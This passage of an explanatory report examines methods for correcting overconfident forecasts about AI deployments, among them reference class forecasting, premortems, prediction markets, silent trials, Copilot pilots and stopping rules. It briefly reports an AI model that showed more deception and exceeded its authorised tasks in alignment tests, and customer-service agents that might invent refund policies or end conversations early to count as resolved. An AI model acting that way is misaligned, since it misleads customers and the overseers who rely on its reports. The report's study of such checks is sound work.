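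An experiment like the one suggested earlier for fifty call centres would give a clearer answer. This time all the centres would use the agent, but only the managers of a random half would review a sample of conversations every week. After six months, the retailer could compare costs and wrongly promised refunds in the two groups. The same independent reviewers would have to count the refunds at all fifty centres, because otherwise the centres with weekly reviews would find more mistakes and could look worse even though their governance was better.

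## Methods for correcting overconfidence, tested outside AI

Reviewing an AI agent's conversations can catch its mistakes after launch, but by then the company has already acted on its forecast by signing a contract or cutting jobs. Researchers have tested several ways to correct forecasts before a decision, though for roads, car sales and quiz questions rather than AI purchases. Some evidence from real organisations supports adjusting a budget by the record of past projects and letting employees bet on results. The evidence for the premortem, a popular workshop exercise, mainly shows that it makes people less confident, which helps only if they were too confident before.

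### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how far each result missed its forecast, and decides where the new project belongs among them. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an estimate that departs from the record needs very robust evidence, including when a sponsor wants to place the project near the favourable end.

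The UK government made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), by a consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database, provides the transport department's current figures. Its data include 5,303 IT projects worldwide. Half of these cost no more than the estimate in their final business case, and 80% cost no more than 1.5 times that estimate.

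Suppose $1 million of the retailer's first-year costs is for connecting the agent to its order and refund systems. Based on this record, a budget of $1 million has a 50% chance of being enough, and $1.5 million has an 80% chance. Including a reserve for surprises in the original $1 million would count them twice, because the adjustment already covers them. The table applies the figures for delays and benefits in the same way.

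| | Retailer's forecast | 50% chance of doing at least this well | 80% chance of doing at least this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Time to launch | 6 months | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| Yearly saving before integration and supervision | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $375,000 |

The most worrying finding is that one in five IT projects delivered less than 15% of the benefits it had promised. A shortfall that large would leave the retailer saving less than $375,000, which is under a third of what it spends on integration and supervision. The one-in-five figure comes from only 211 projects, though, because few organisations measure benefits after launch.

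The answer also depends on when the planner makes the estimate and which past projects they compare it with. If the estimate comes from the earliest stage of planning, the budget with an 80% chance of being enough rises to $2.1 million. If the retailer used only the 36 UK projects with data on delays, its six-month launch schedule would become nine months for a 50% chance of finishing on time and more than 14 months for an 80% chance. Even the figures for railways have changed. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg added 40% to a rail budget to give it an even chance of being enough, while the 2020 data imply 19%.

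Finding suitable projects with valid data is the hardest part of the method, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The transport department's consultants consider 20 to 30 similar projects enough. With so few, the 80% figure depends on the worst four to six, so one unusually bad project can change it considerably.

### Whether budgets became more accurate

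The main test of the UK policy is *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). It examined 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and found that they cost 5% more than their budgets on average. An earlier study of 50 large public projects from before the policy found an average overrun of 38%.

This is a large improvement, but the two groups included different kinds of projects. Larger budgets also reduce overruns even if cost estimates are no more accurate. A government could almost eliminate overruns by tripling every budget. The average of 5% suggests that the UK didn't add far too much, although Park notes that organisations tend to spend money once it is in the budget.

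Park also compared the UK projects with 68 in the United States, where planners did not use the method. UK planners aimed to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% did. US planners aimed for a 70% chance, but only 53% of their projects stayed within budget. With only 39 projects, the UK result could easily be chance, but the US shortfall is too large to be chance. The two countries may differ in other ways, and Park could not include cancelled projects, which were probably among the worst.

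Reference class forecasting seems to have corrected the average more than the individual forecasts. The standard deviation of overruns was about 40 percentage points in the UK and 27 in the United States, and one UK project cost 176% more than its budget. The method is based on how projects of a certain kind usually turn out, so planners can't use it to identify which of them will go badly wrong.

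*Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* compared the method with two common alternatives on data from real projects. One simulates a plan many times with random costs and delays, and the other extrapolates from a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time. As Park points out, such studies apply the method to finished projects, so they can't show what happens when sponsors know that someone will adjust their estimates.

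### Extreme overruns in IT projects

A typical IT project costs about what was budgeted, which makes the few very large overruns easy to overlook. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost exactly its estimate, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average because a minority had very large overruns. The worst was a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

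About 11% of the projects (495) cost more than twice their estimate. A company that runs 20 independent projects with this risk has about an 89% chance of at least one such overrun. It could run out of money even if its median forecasts for all 20 were accurate.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the large overruns follow a power law, in which extreme results are much more common than under a normal distribution. For values of *x* above two, the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is proportional to *x* to the power of −1.3. A project that has already cost twice its estimate therefore has about a 41% chance (2 to the power of −1.3) of reaching four times its estimate, so a manager who assumes the worst is over will often be wrong.

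They suggest that these overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so one problem can cause many more. In a simulation of a system with 300 components, a fault in one component produced a similar pattern of overruns. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but they did not test it on real projects. If the explanation is right, the retailer should worry less about the agent itself than about how many other systems the agent connects to.

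The true risk may be higher than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached shared their data, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects better. The data also exclude abandoned projects. A 50% reserve would cover most overruns but not the extreme ones, so the retailer also needs to decide in advance how much it will spend before it stops.

### Past projects and new technology

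One objection to the outside view is that no past project resembles an AI system, because the technology can change within months, as it did between METR's first two trials. Published failure rates for AI projects are too unreliable to use instead. Flyvbjerg concedes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes.

But much of an AI project isn't new. The retailer still has to connect the agent to old databases, correct its records of customers' orders and persuade staff to change how they work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of IT cost overruns in their data from 2002 to 2014, even though smartphones and cloud computing spread during that period.

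This supports using the retailer's reference class of old IT projects to estimate an AI project's budget and schedule. The agent's resolution rate depends on the model, so the retailer could estimate that from tests on its own enquiries instead. The argument would be weaker if AI did most of the integration work, because cost estimates based on old projects might then be too high. The retailer could check for this by comparing its most recent projects with its older ones.

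Even for ordinary projects, similarity is a matter of judgement. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers for *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* to find out what similarity might depend on. A company without a database can at least ask its managers which past projects the new one reminds them of. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* tested a version of this with 55 people who had some expertise. They forecast more accurately when they recalled similar projects than when they relied on unaided judgement, and working in groups improved the results further. Managers probably remember dramatic projects best, so the company should check their memories against its accounts.

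### Premortems

In a premortem, team members imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. Collins, in *The premortem*, repeats advocates' usual claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The claim goes beyond the study it cites, a 1989 paper in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington counted the reasons people gave to explain an event. A longer list may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the reasons are correct or that anyone's forecast has improved. The retailer's team might list 13 possible causes of failure instead of 10 and still miss the one that ruins the project.

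In a later experiment described by Collins, Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

Lowering someone's confidence improves their judgement only if they were overconfident. Suppose a premortem reduces a sponsor's confidence in a launch date from 90% to 70%. The forecast has improved if such launches are on time 60% of the time, but worsened if they are on time 90% of the time. The experiment had no outcome to compare with the students' confidence, so it can't show whether their judgement improved or worsened.

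*Improving Planning* also tested premortems with army cadets planning field exercises, and Gandhi (2021) tested them with people recruited online to predict basketball and fantasy football results. Neither group resembles a sponsor who hopes to win a budget. A premortem is still worth doing because it takes perhaps an hour and may reveal a risk that the retailer can then test, but it shouldn't replace an adjustment based on past results.

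### Considering the opposite and practising with feedback

A simpler exercise is to ask people why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), had people answer quiz questions and say how likely each answer was to be correct. People who wrote down a reason against their answer gave more realistic probabilities. Writing down a reason in favour made no difference, probably because people had already thought of one.

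In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. They told some to be as fair as possible, and asked others to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The second instruction reduced bias more. An investment committee could likewise ask whether it would have trusted a three-week pilot in which the agent performed badly.

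These experiments measured the effects almost immediately, so they don't show that people keep considering the opposite without reminders. A company would have to include the question in every business case, and sponsors could easily start answering it without thinking.

Practice with feedback can produce longer-lasting improvements. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions and told them after each session how their stated probabilities compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. But the benefit carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others, so a manager who becomes well calibrated on trivia questions may still be overconfident about software.

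Training has also helped with forecasts of real events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues studied volunteers in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. They randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training on topics such as base rates. The training made forecasts more accurate, lowering Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes) by 6% to 11%.

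That is a good result for an hour's work, but it is too small to correct a business case that expects twice the true saving. The volunteers, like weather forecasters, also had far more practice than the retailer's managers get. The managers could get more by forecasting the agent's resolution rate every week and recording how often they were right. They might get better at that forecast, though the skill may not carry over to forecasting three-year savings.

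### Internal prediction markets

In an internal prediction market, employees buy and sell contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as a product launching on time. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 40 cents, the price implies about a 40% chance of the event. Employees who believe the price is wrong can profit by trading, so the price combines information from people who might never speak up in a meeting.

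*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studies markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. The table compares the markets' squared errors with those of the companies' experts.

| Company | Traders | What the markets forecast | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 902 | Weekly car sales | 26% |
| Google | 1,465 | Demand for its products | 27% |
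| Koch | 57 | Economic and other figures | 8% to 9% |

Ford's market faced the toughest competition, because the company employs professional sales forecasters. A 26% reduction in squared error means the typical error fell by about 14%. With only 78 forecasts, a difference this large could still be chance (p = 0.10). The experts at Google and Koch were mostly helping to set up the markets and may have put less effort into their forecasts. The prizes were small, and Koch offered none, so a market doesn't require large prizes.

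Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that when traders put a project's chance of meeting its deadline at 50%, the true chance was about 25%. Members of the project team, their friends, and new employees were more likely to bet on success. A rise in Google's share price also made traders more optimistic the next day.

The optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. Experienced and successful traders bet against the biased prices, while unsuccessful traders tended to stop trading. A retailer that set up a market for a single AI launch would get optimistic prices like the early ones. Ford's market on new car features also did badly, but it ran for only about two weeks, which gave traders little time to learn.

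The markets did influence some decisions. Ford said it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of trading. At Google, traders correctly doubted that the company would fill a senior post that had been vacant for six quarters. An executive told staff that the harsh betting had prompted a review of the plan, and Google filled the post the following quarter.

Accuracy didn't guarantee that managers would welcome the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers closed or limited markets that had predicted problems with projects. The blog post *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) cites the economist Robin Hanson's point that the companies in the study discontinued their markets, though Google later started a new one (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, 2021). Managers may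 have had legitimate reasons for closing a market, such as the risk of creating inside information about a listed company. But a chief executive who has publicly promised an AI launch may also not want its odds displayed on the company's home page.

### Sponsors who gain from overstating

Flyvbjerg warned that a sponsor who deliberately overstates a project's merits can game a forecasting method. Suppose the retailer's committee adds 50% to every integration budget, and the sponsor expects to spend $1 million. The sponsor can write $670,000 in the business case, which the committee adjusts to about $1 million, so the project looks as cheap as it would have without the adjustment. The sponsor could also choose a reference class of successful projects, or run a premortem and leave the most serious risk out of the minutes.

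Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether reference class forecasting works when sponsors distort forecasts deliberately. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political and economic pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate distortion too, if an independent body does the check, because the forecast then comes from past results instead of the sponsor's opinion. The small overruns that Park found in UK public projects are consistent with Kahneman's view, but she couldn't measure how many sponsors had been dishonest.

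*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* examines a 23.6 billion kroner Danish government plan to replace the country's railway signals. The plan missed its objectives despite the use of reference class forecasting. One failure doesn't refute the method, which allows for some projects failing. The article's explanation is that the parties who help produce any estimate still shape it. If those parties want the project to go ahead, someone else needs to choose the past projects for comparison and calculate the adjustment.

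Some indirect evidence supports separating forecasters from project sponsors. In Google's internal prediction market, people betting on their own team's projects were too optimistic. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. They understood the work but had less to gain from a favourable forecast.

Making forecasters bear some of the financial risk of their errors may also help. Before the UK adopted reference class forecasting, 11 privately financed public projects overran by 1% on average, compared with 47% for 39 conventional ones. The private investors had taken on some of the risk, so they had a reason to check the costs carefully. But they may also have included larger reserves or chosen easier projects. In Park's later sample, the eight privately financed projects overran by 9% and the conventional ones by 4%, so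 the earlier result is weak evidence that sharing the risk makes forecasts more accurate.

Penalties can also distort forecasts. If the retailer cuts a sponsor's bonus whenever savings fall short, the sponsor will promise too little, and the retailer may reject good projects. Rewarding sponsors for accurate forecasts avoids this, but only if they are still in the job when the result arrives and someone else measures it.

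The table shows how far each method has come from an experiment to a real decision.

| Method | What researchers measured | In whom | Effect | Did a real decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Cost overruns | 39 UK transport projects, compared with 50 earlier public projects | Average overrun of 5% instead of 38% | Yes, planners adjusted the budgets |
| Premortem | Confidence in a plan | 178 students | Fell about twice as much as with other exercises | No |
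| Writing a reason against one's answer | Match between confidence and accuracy | People answering quiz questions | Improved | No |
| Short forecasting training | Accuracy of probabilities | Volunteers in forecasting tournaments | 6% to 11% better | No |
| Prediction markets | Squared error compared with experts | Employees of three companies | 8% to 27% lower | Yes, at Ford and Google |
| Private investors sharing the risk | Cost overruns | 50 UK public projects | 1% instead of 47%, but not in a later sample | Yes, in how the projects were financed |

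## Checks made on AI systems before deployment

A company can correct its forecast of an AI agent's performance by looking at past projects, and it can also test the agent before customers depend on it. Hospitals, government departments and AI developers have tried such checks. A check is useful if it finds real problems and the people in charge then decide differently. There is good evidence that checks find problems, less evidence that they change decisions, and hardly any evidence that the new decisions turn out better.

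### Testing on the company's own cases

Local validation means testing a product on the buyer's own data and cases before relying on it. The retailer could draw 400 of last year's enquiries at random, including the rambling and badly spelled ones that a vendor might leave out, and have two experienced employees grade the agent's replies. Before the employees see any replies, the retailer should write down what counts as success, such as a correct answer that no employee has to complete.

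It should also choose a pass mark in advance. The break-even rate, 24% of enquiries resolved, would be a poor pass mark because an agent that only just breaks even would pass about half the time. If the mark is 28%, that agent will pass less than 4% of the time, while one that truly resolves 30% will pass about 82% of the time. The mark should be set before the test because a sponsor who has seen a score of 26% will be tempted to argue for a lower one.

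The agent's score should be compared with present practice. The graders can mark employees' replies to the same enquiries, mixed in with the agent's so that they don't know who wrote which. An agent that wrongly promises a refund in 1% of cases is an improvement if employees do so in 2%, but it makes this mistake five times as often as they do if their rate is 0.2%.

Rare cases that could be very expensive need their own test. Suppose 2% of enquiries are about injuries from faulty goods. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them, and an agent that handled all eight correctly might still get up to 31% of such enquiries wrong (the 95% upper limit). If the retailer tested the agent on 300 of these enquiries and it made no mistakes, the limit would fall to 1%.

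The pass mark can also depend on the task. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* describes tests of a chatbot that asks patients about circumstances that affect their health. The chatbot's developers set separate thresholds for screening patients and for interviewing them. The retailer could likewise let its agent answer questions about deliveries before letting it handle refunds. The chatbot's developers tested it on synthetic data, which was quick and put no patients at risk, but real patients may behave differently.

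### Silent trials

Testing on past cases can't reveal everything that will go wrong in use. In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but its output doesn't affect any decisions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong and colleagues (2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to estimate the chance of a blockage that required surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions.

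The doctors could not see the predictions. This was essential because the researchers counted a blockage as real if the infant eventually needed an operation. If the predictions had influenced the surgeons, the model could have looked accurate just because they followed it.

The model's AUROC was 0.90 during development but only 0.50 in the first silent trial, which is no better than guessing, according to *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery*. The trial exposed a failure that the development data had hidden, and the team used the results to fix the model. The revised model scored 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent data. A score on the cases that guided the changes would be somewhat inflated, so new cases provide a fairer test.

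Checks before deployment should measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model during a silent trial and recording how often data are missing, how long predictions take and how often the model can't support a patient. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends separate results for different groups of patients and tests on deliberately difficult inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants.

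The retailer would learn less from a silent trial than a hospital would. The ultrasound model makes a prediction that researchers can later compare with what happened. A customer-service agent holds a conversation, and if an employee sends a different reply, nobody can know how the customer would have answered the agent. The retailer could compare the agent's first reply, and any refund it tried to issue, with what the employee did, but its engineers would have to stop those refunds from going through. To measure the resolution rate, the retailer would need to let the agent talk to real customers.

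Even in medicine, silent trials are uncommon. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running them in pathology laboratories, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that the same review found researchers described and reported the trials in very different ways and had no formal guidance. Hospitals may be less likely to publish a trial that led them to drop a product, so published trials may understate how often this happens.

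Simpler local tests are much more common. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey from 2023, in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. These figures don't show how many hospitals changed their plans because of the results.

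*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes Stanford Health Care's reviews of six AI systems, which covered ethics, likely usefulness, finances and technical feasibility. Two of the six moved on to planning and implementation. Approval of all six would have been more worrying, but the other four may have been delayed for reasons unrelated to the review, and six systems are too few to estimate reliably how often reviewed systems move forward.

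A system can pass a silent trial and still do no good, because accurate predictions help only if people act on them. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI, nearly half of which found no improvement in patients' outcomes despite good technical results. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged as a treatment is, by what happens to patients.

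### Controlled pilots and the choice of measure

A controlled pilot puts a system into real use for some people or cases and compares the results with those of a group that carries on as before. The retailer's software could send a random half of enquiries to the agent as they arrive, so that the project team couldn't pick the easy ones. The retailer should count every enquiry it sends to the agent, including those the agent passes to an employee. Otherwise the agent could score very well by passing on everything difficult.

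The result of a check can depend on what the company measures. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who used AI tools with similar developers and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with agents that work interactively with a developer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

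Coding activity here means commits, which are saved sets of changes to code. Commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and software releases 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. A company that required output to rise by at least 40% to keep its AI tools would keep them if it counted commits or projects and cancel them if it counted releases.

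Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and persuade people to use it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that coding and human effort start with equal weight in the standard formula and human effort stays the same. Raising coding by 180% would then raise output by 24%, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

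The developers chose when to adopt AI. Some may have done so just as they started a big project, which would make AI's effect on commits look too large. An agent may also split the same work into more commits than a person would. Releases are harder to inflate in this way, but they take longer to appear, so a pilot of a few weeks might miss some of the benefit. The retailer faces the same choice between measures. It could count the agent's replies, the enquiries it resolves or the total cost of serving customers, but only the total cost belongs in the business case.

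### Copilot in the UK government

Several UK government departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word, Excel and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave it to 20,000 staff at 12 organisations for three months and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. The figure comes from 7,115 users who each chose a range for the time they thought they had saved. The evaluators used the midpoint of each range and counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

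If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but it shows how much the result depends on who answered. The trial also had no comparison group, as the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) points out.

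That department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without licences. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But the department had no measurements from before the trial, and staff had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, avoided much of this selection bias by allocating 3,000 licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of about 60 minutes a week, after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

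| Trial | Who got licences | Source of the time saving | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff at 12 organisations | Users' estimates | 26 minutes |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | Answers from users and non-users | 19 minutes |
| HMRC | 3,000 staff chosen at random | Users' estimates, adjusted | About 12 minutes |

The trials that did more to correct for bias produced lower estimates, although the departments and questions also differed. All three still rely on people's impressions of their own time, and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged theirs.

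The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) asked users to keep a diary of each task, the time it took and the time they thought it would have taken without Copilot. It then asked whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would normally have done the task. If either answer was no, it counted the time as a loss. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

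The evaluators also watched six Copilot users and five non-users carry out short tasks. They timed the work, and an analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored it from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
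| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data, although the diaries had shown a time saving. They made slides much faster, but the slides were full of mistakes, which a pilot that measured only time would have missed. They summarised reports faster and more accurately. Only 11 people took part, so differences in skill could explain much of these results, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. The trial also used a version of Copilot from late 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current versions.

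The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Some staff spent the time on more strategic work or training sessions. Others took a walk at lunchtime, which the department can't count as a saving.

Employers have expanded their use of Copilot after favourable trials. HMRC began a rollout with 32,000 licences in 2025 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year, according to Horton's *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (2025). NHS England offered Copilot to 505,000 staff after a 30,000-person trial with a reported saving of 43 minutes a day, according to Constantin's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (2026).

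These decisions may have been right even if the estimated savings were too high. Suppose a licence costs $30 a month and an hour of staff time costs $30. The licence then pays for itself if it frees one useful hour a month, or about three minutes per working day. An employer would buy it whether the true saving was 12 minutes a day or 26, but not if staff produced nothing more with the time. A better pilot would therefore measure work, such as the number of tax queries that a team correctly answers each week.

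### Assurance reviews and their costs

Companies can also ask reviewers to examine an AI system's design, data and controls before launch. In its September 2026 survey, EY found that 92% of companies using formal assurance reviews had identified problems through them, and that the reviews had changed deployment decisions. This is the most direct survey evidence that such checks affect companies' decisions.

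But EY sells assurance services, and its survey didn't compare the companies with similar ones that launched systems without a review. The 92% figure also doesn't show how serious the problems were. Reviewers who look hard enough will usually find something, perhaps a missing document or a vague policy. The companies that found nothing may have had good systems or poor reviewers. A survey would be more useful if it measured what share of reviews led a company to stop or redesign a system, and what the review cost.

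In OneTrust's survey, 96% of decision-makers said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. EconoTimes reports that the 1,200 respondents worked in eight markets for organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million.

The two findings are compatible. If reviewers find that the retailer's agent leaks addresses, and engineers spend six weeks fixing it, the company has found a problem and also slowed a project. The 96% would include both this delay and a six-week wait for a signature. Companies can tell the two apart only if they record the reason for each delay.

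The value of a review depends on how often managers act on its findings. If a review has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $500,000, and managers act on half of such findings, the review is worth $50,000 before its own costs. If they acted on every finding, it would be worth $100,000. Few companies seem to collect the data for this calculation. In a KPMG survey that EconoTimes also describes, only 28% of companies tracked operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI.

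### Two examples from AI developers

Companies that build AI models also test them before release. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

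In this case, a check found a problem and changed a decision at a company with strong commercial reasons to release the model. Nobody can measure the harm this prevented, because the model never went into general use. That makes it hard to reward people for good checks, while the sponsor of a cancelled project can point to the lost sales.

METR provided a different kind of check in November 2026, when it reviewed a risk report Anthropic had published in August. METR judged that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to prepare for more capable models. Anthropic's staff knew far more about the company than METR did, but they were assessing their own work, as a project's sponsor does. METR had no product to release, and it had access to Anthropic's internal data for a related assessment.

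The review found a problem in a forecast of risk, and few checks on companies' AI purchases look for such problems. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the review changed any decision about training or releasing models. The retailer could set up a similar review on a small scale by asking someone outside the project to check the risk estimates as well as the agent.

### Staged rollout and stopping rules

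After these checks, a company can still limit the damage from a mistake by starting small. The retailer could give the agent 1% of its enquiries for four weeks, then 10% for eight weeks, and expand further only if the results are good. A bad agent would then reach far fewer customers before someone noticed.

Passing an early stage is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. The first stage would cover about 770 enquiries. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 enquiries, the retailer has about a 7% chance of seeing one in that stage. The second stage would cover about 15,400 more, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 79%. A sponsor who takes four weeks without a serious mistake as proof of safety makes the same error as the people who trusted a manager after a near miss.

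Expanding in stages also won't help much unless the company has decided what would make it stop. A good stopping rule specifies the measure, the limit and who can switch the system off without asking the sponsor. The retailer must also allow for chance. If it tolerates wrong refund promises in 1% of conversations, a weekly review of 200 random conversations should find about two when the system is at that limit, but the number will vary by chance.

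| Stop if a week's sample contains | Chance of a needless stop in six months | Chance of stopping within four weeks if the error rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more wrong promises | About 35% | 96% |
| 8 or more wrong promises | Under 3% | 69% |

The right rule depends on how much harm an error could do. The retailer can use the slower rule if a wrong promise costs it $20, but a hospital whose system might miss sepsis should accept more false alarms. A stop can also be temporary, so a needless one may cause only a few days' delay.

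There is little evidence on how well organisations apply such rules. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that called for clear ownership, feedback and plans for retiring medical AI, but limited evidence of how hospitals monitor, change or retire models in practice. A company may struggle to stop a system after moving the staff who used to do the work. The retailer should therefore keep enough staff until the last stage ends to take back the enquiries, and include their wages in the business case.

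### Payment by results

A contract can tie the vendor's fee to the system's performance. The retailer already has a simple version, in which it pays $1 only for each enquiry the agent resolves. This protects the retailer less than it might expect, because at a resolution rate of 20% it would break even only if the vendor refunded its whole fee. To be well protected, the retailer would need the vendor to share the cost of integration.

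A guarantee can also reveal what the vendor believes. Suppose the retailer asks for a payment of $500,000 if the agent resolves less than 40% of enquiries in its first year. A vendor that sees a 10% chance of this expects the clause to cost $50,000 and might accept it for a slightly higher price. A vendor that sees an 80% chance expects to lose $400,000 and will probably refuse. A vendor that believes its own hype would accept and lose money, but the retailer would get some compensation.

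Both sides may try to influence the measurement. The vendor gains if the agent ends conversations early and counts them as resolved, while the retailer could reduce its bill by sending the agent the hardest enquiries. To limit this, they can agree to assign enquiries at random and have an outsider grade a sample. The contract also needs separate terms for harm, because an agent that invents refund policies could still meet a target for resolved enquiries.

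There seems to be no study of whether AI purchases turn out better under such contracts. The closest evidence, from privately financed public projects in which investors share the risk of overruns, is mixed. Vendors with good products may be more willing to accept these terms, so a simple comparison of contracts with and without them would overstate the terms' effect.

### A trial of the checks themselves

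Most of this evidence shows that a check can find problems. To learn whether checks lead to better decisions, researchers would have to randomly assign the checks rather than the AI. They could recruit companies or hospitals with 200 AI systems awaiting approval and record each sponsor's forecast of benefits and harm. An independent team would then run a silent trial of every system but show decision-makers the results for only a randomly chosen half of the systems.

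Keeping some results secret from decision-makers allows a fair comparison. If they approved 80% of systems without the results and 60% with them, the results would have changed decisions. The researchers would also know how the rejected systems had performed in the silent trial. A separate safety board would see every result and could reveal any serious danger immediately.

The researchers would follow all 200 proposals for perhaps two years. They would count the savings, the harm to customers, and the cost of the checks and delays. The same outside reviewers would measure both groups. If one committee handles several proposals, what it learns from one result could affect its other decisions. The researchers could then randomise whole organisations, as *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* describes for trials of medical AI in clinics and hospitals.

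With 100 systems in each group, a fall in approvals from 80% to 60% would be too large to attribute to chance. An effect on savings would be much harder to detect, because a few very large overruns could dominate the average, as they do in other IT projects. The researchers might need several hundred systems to detect it, or they could first test whether showing people the results makes their forecasts more accurate.
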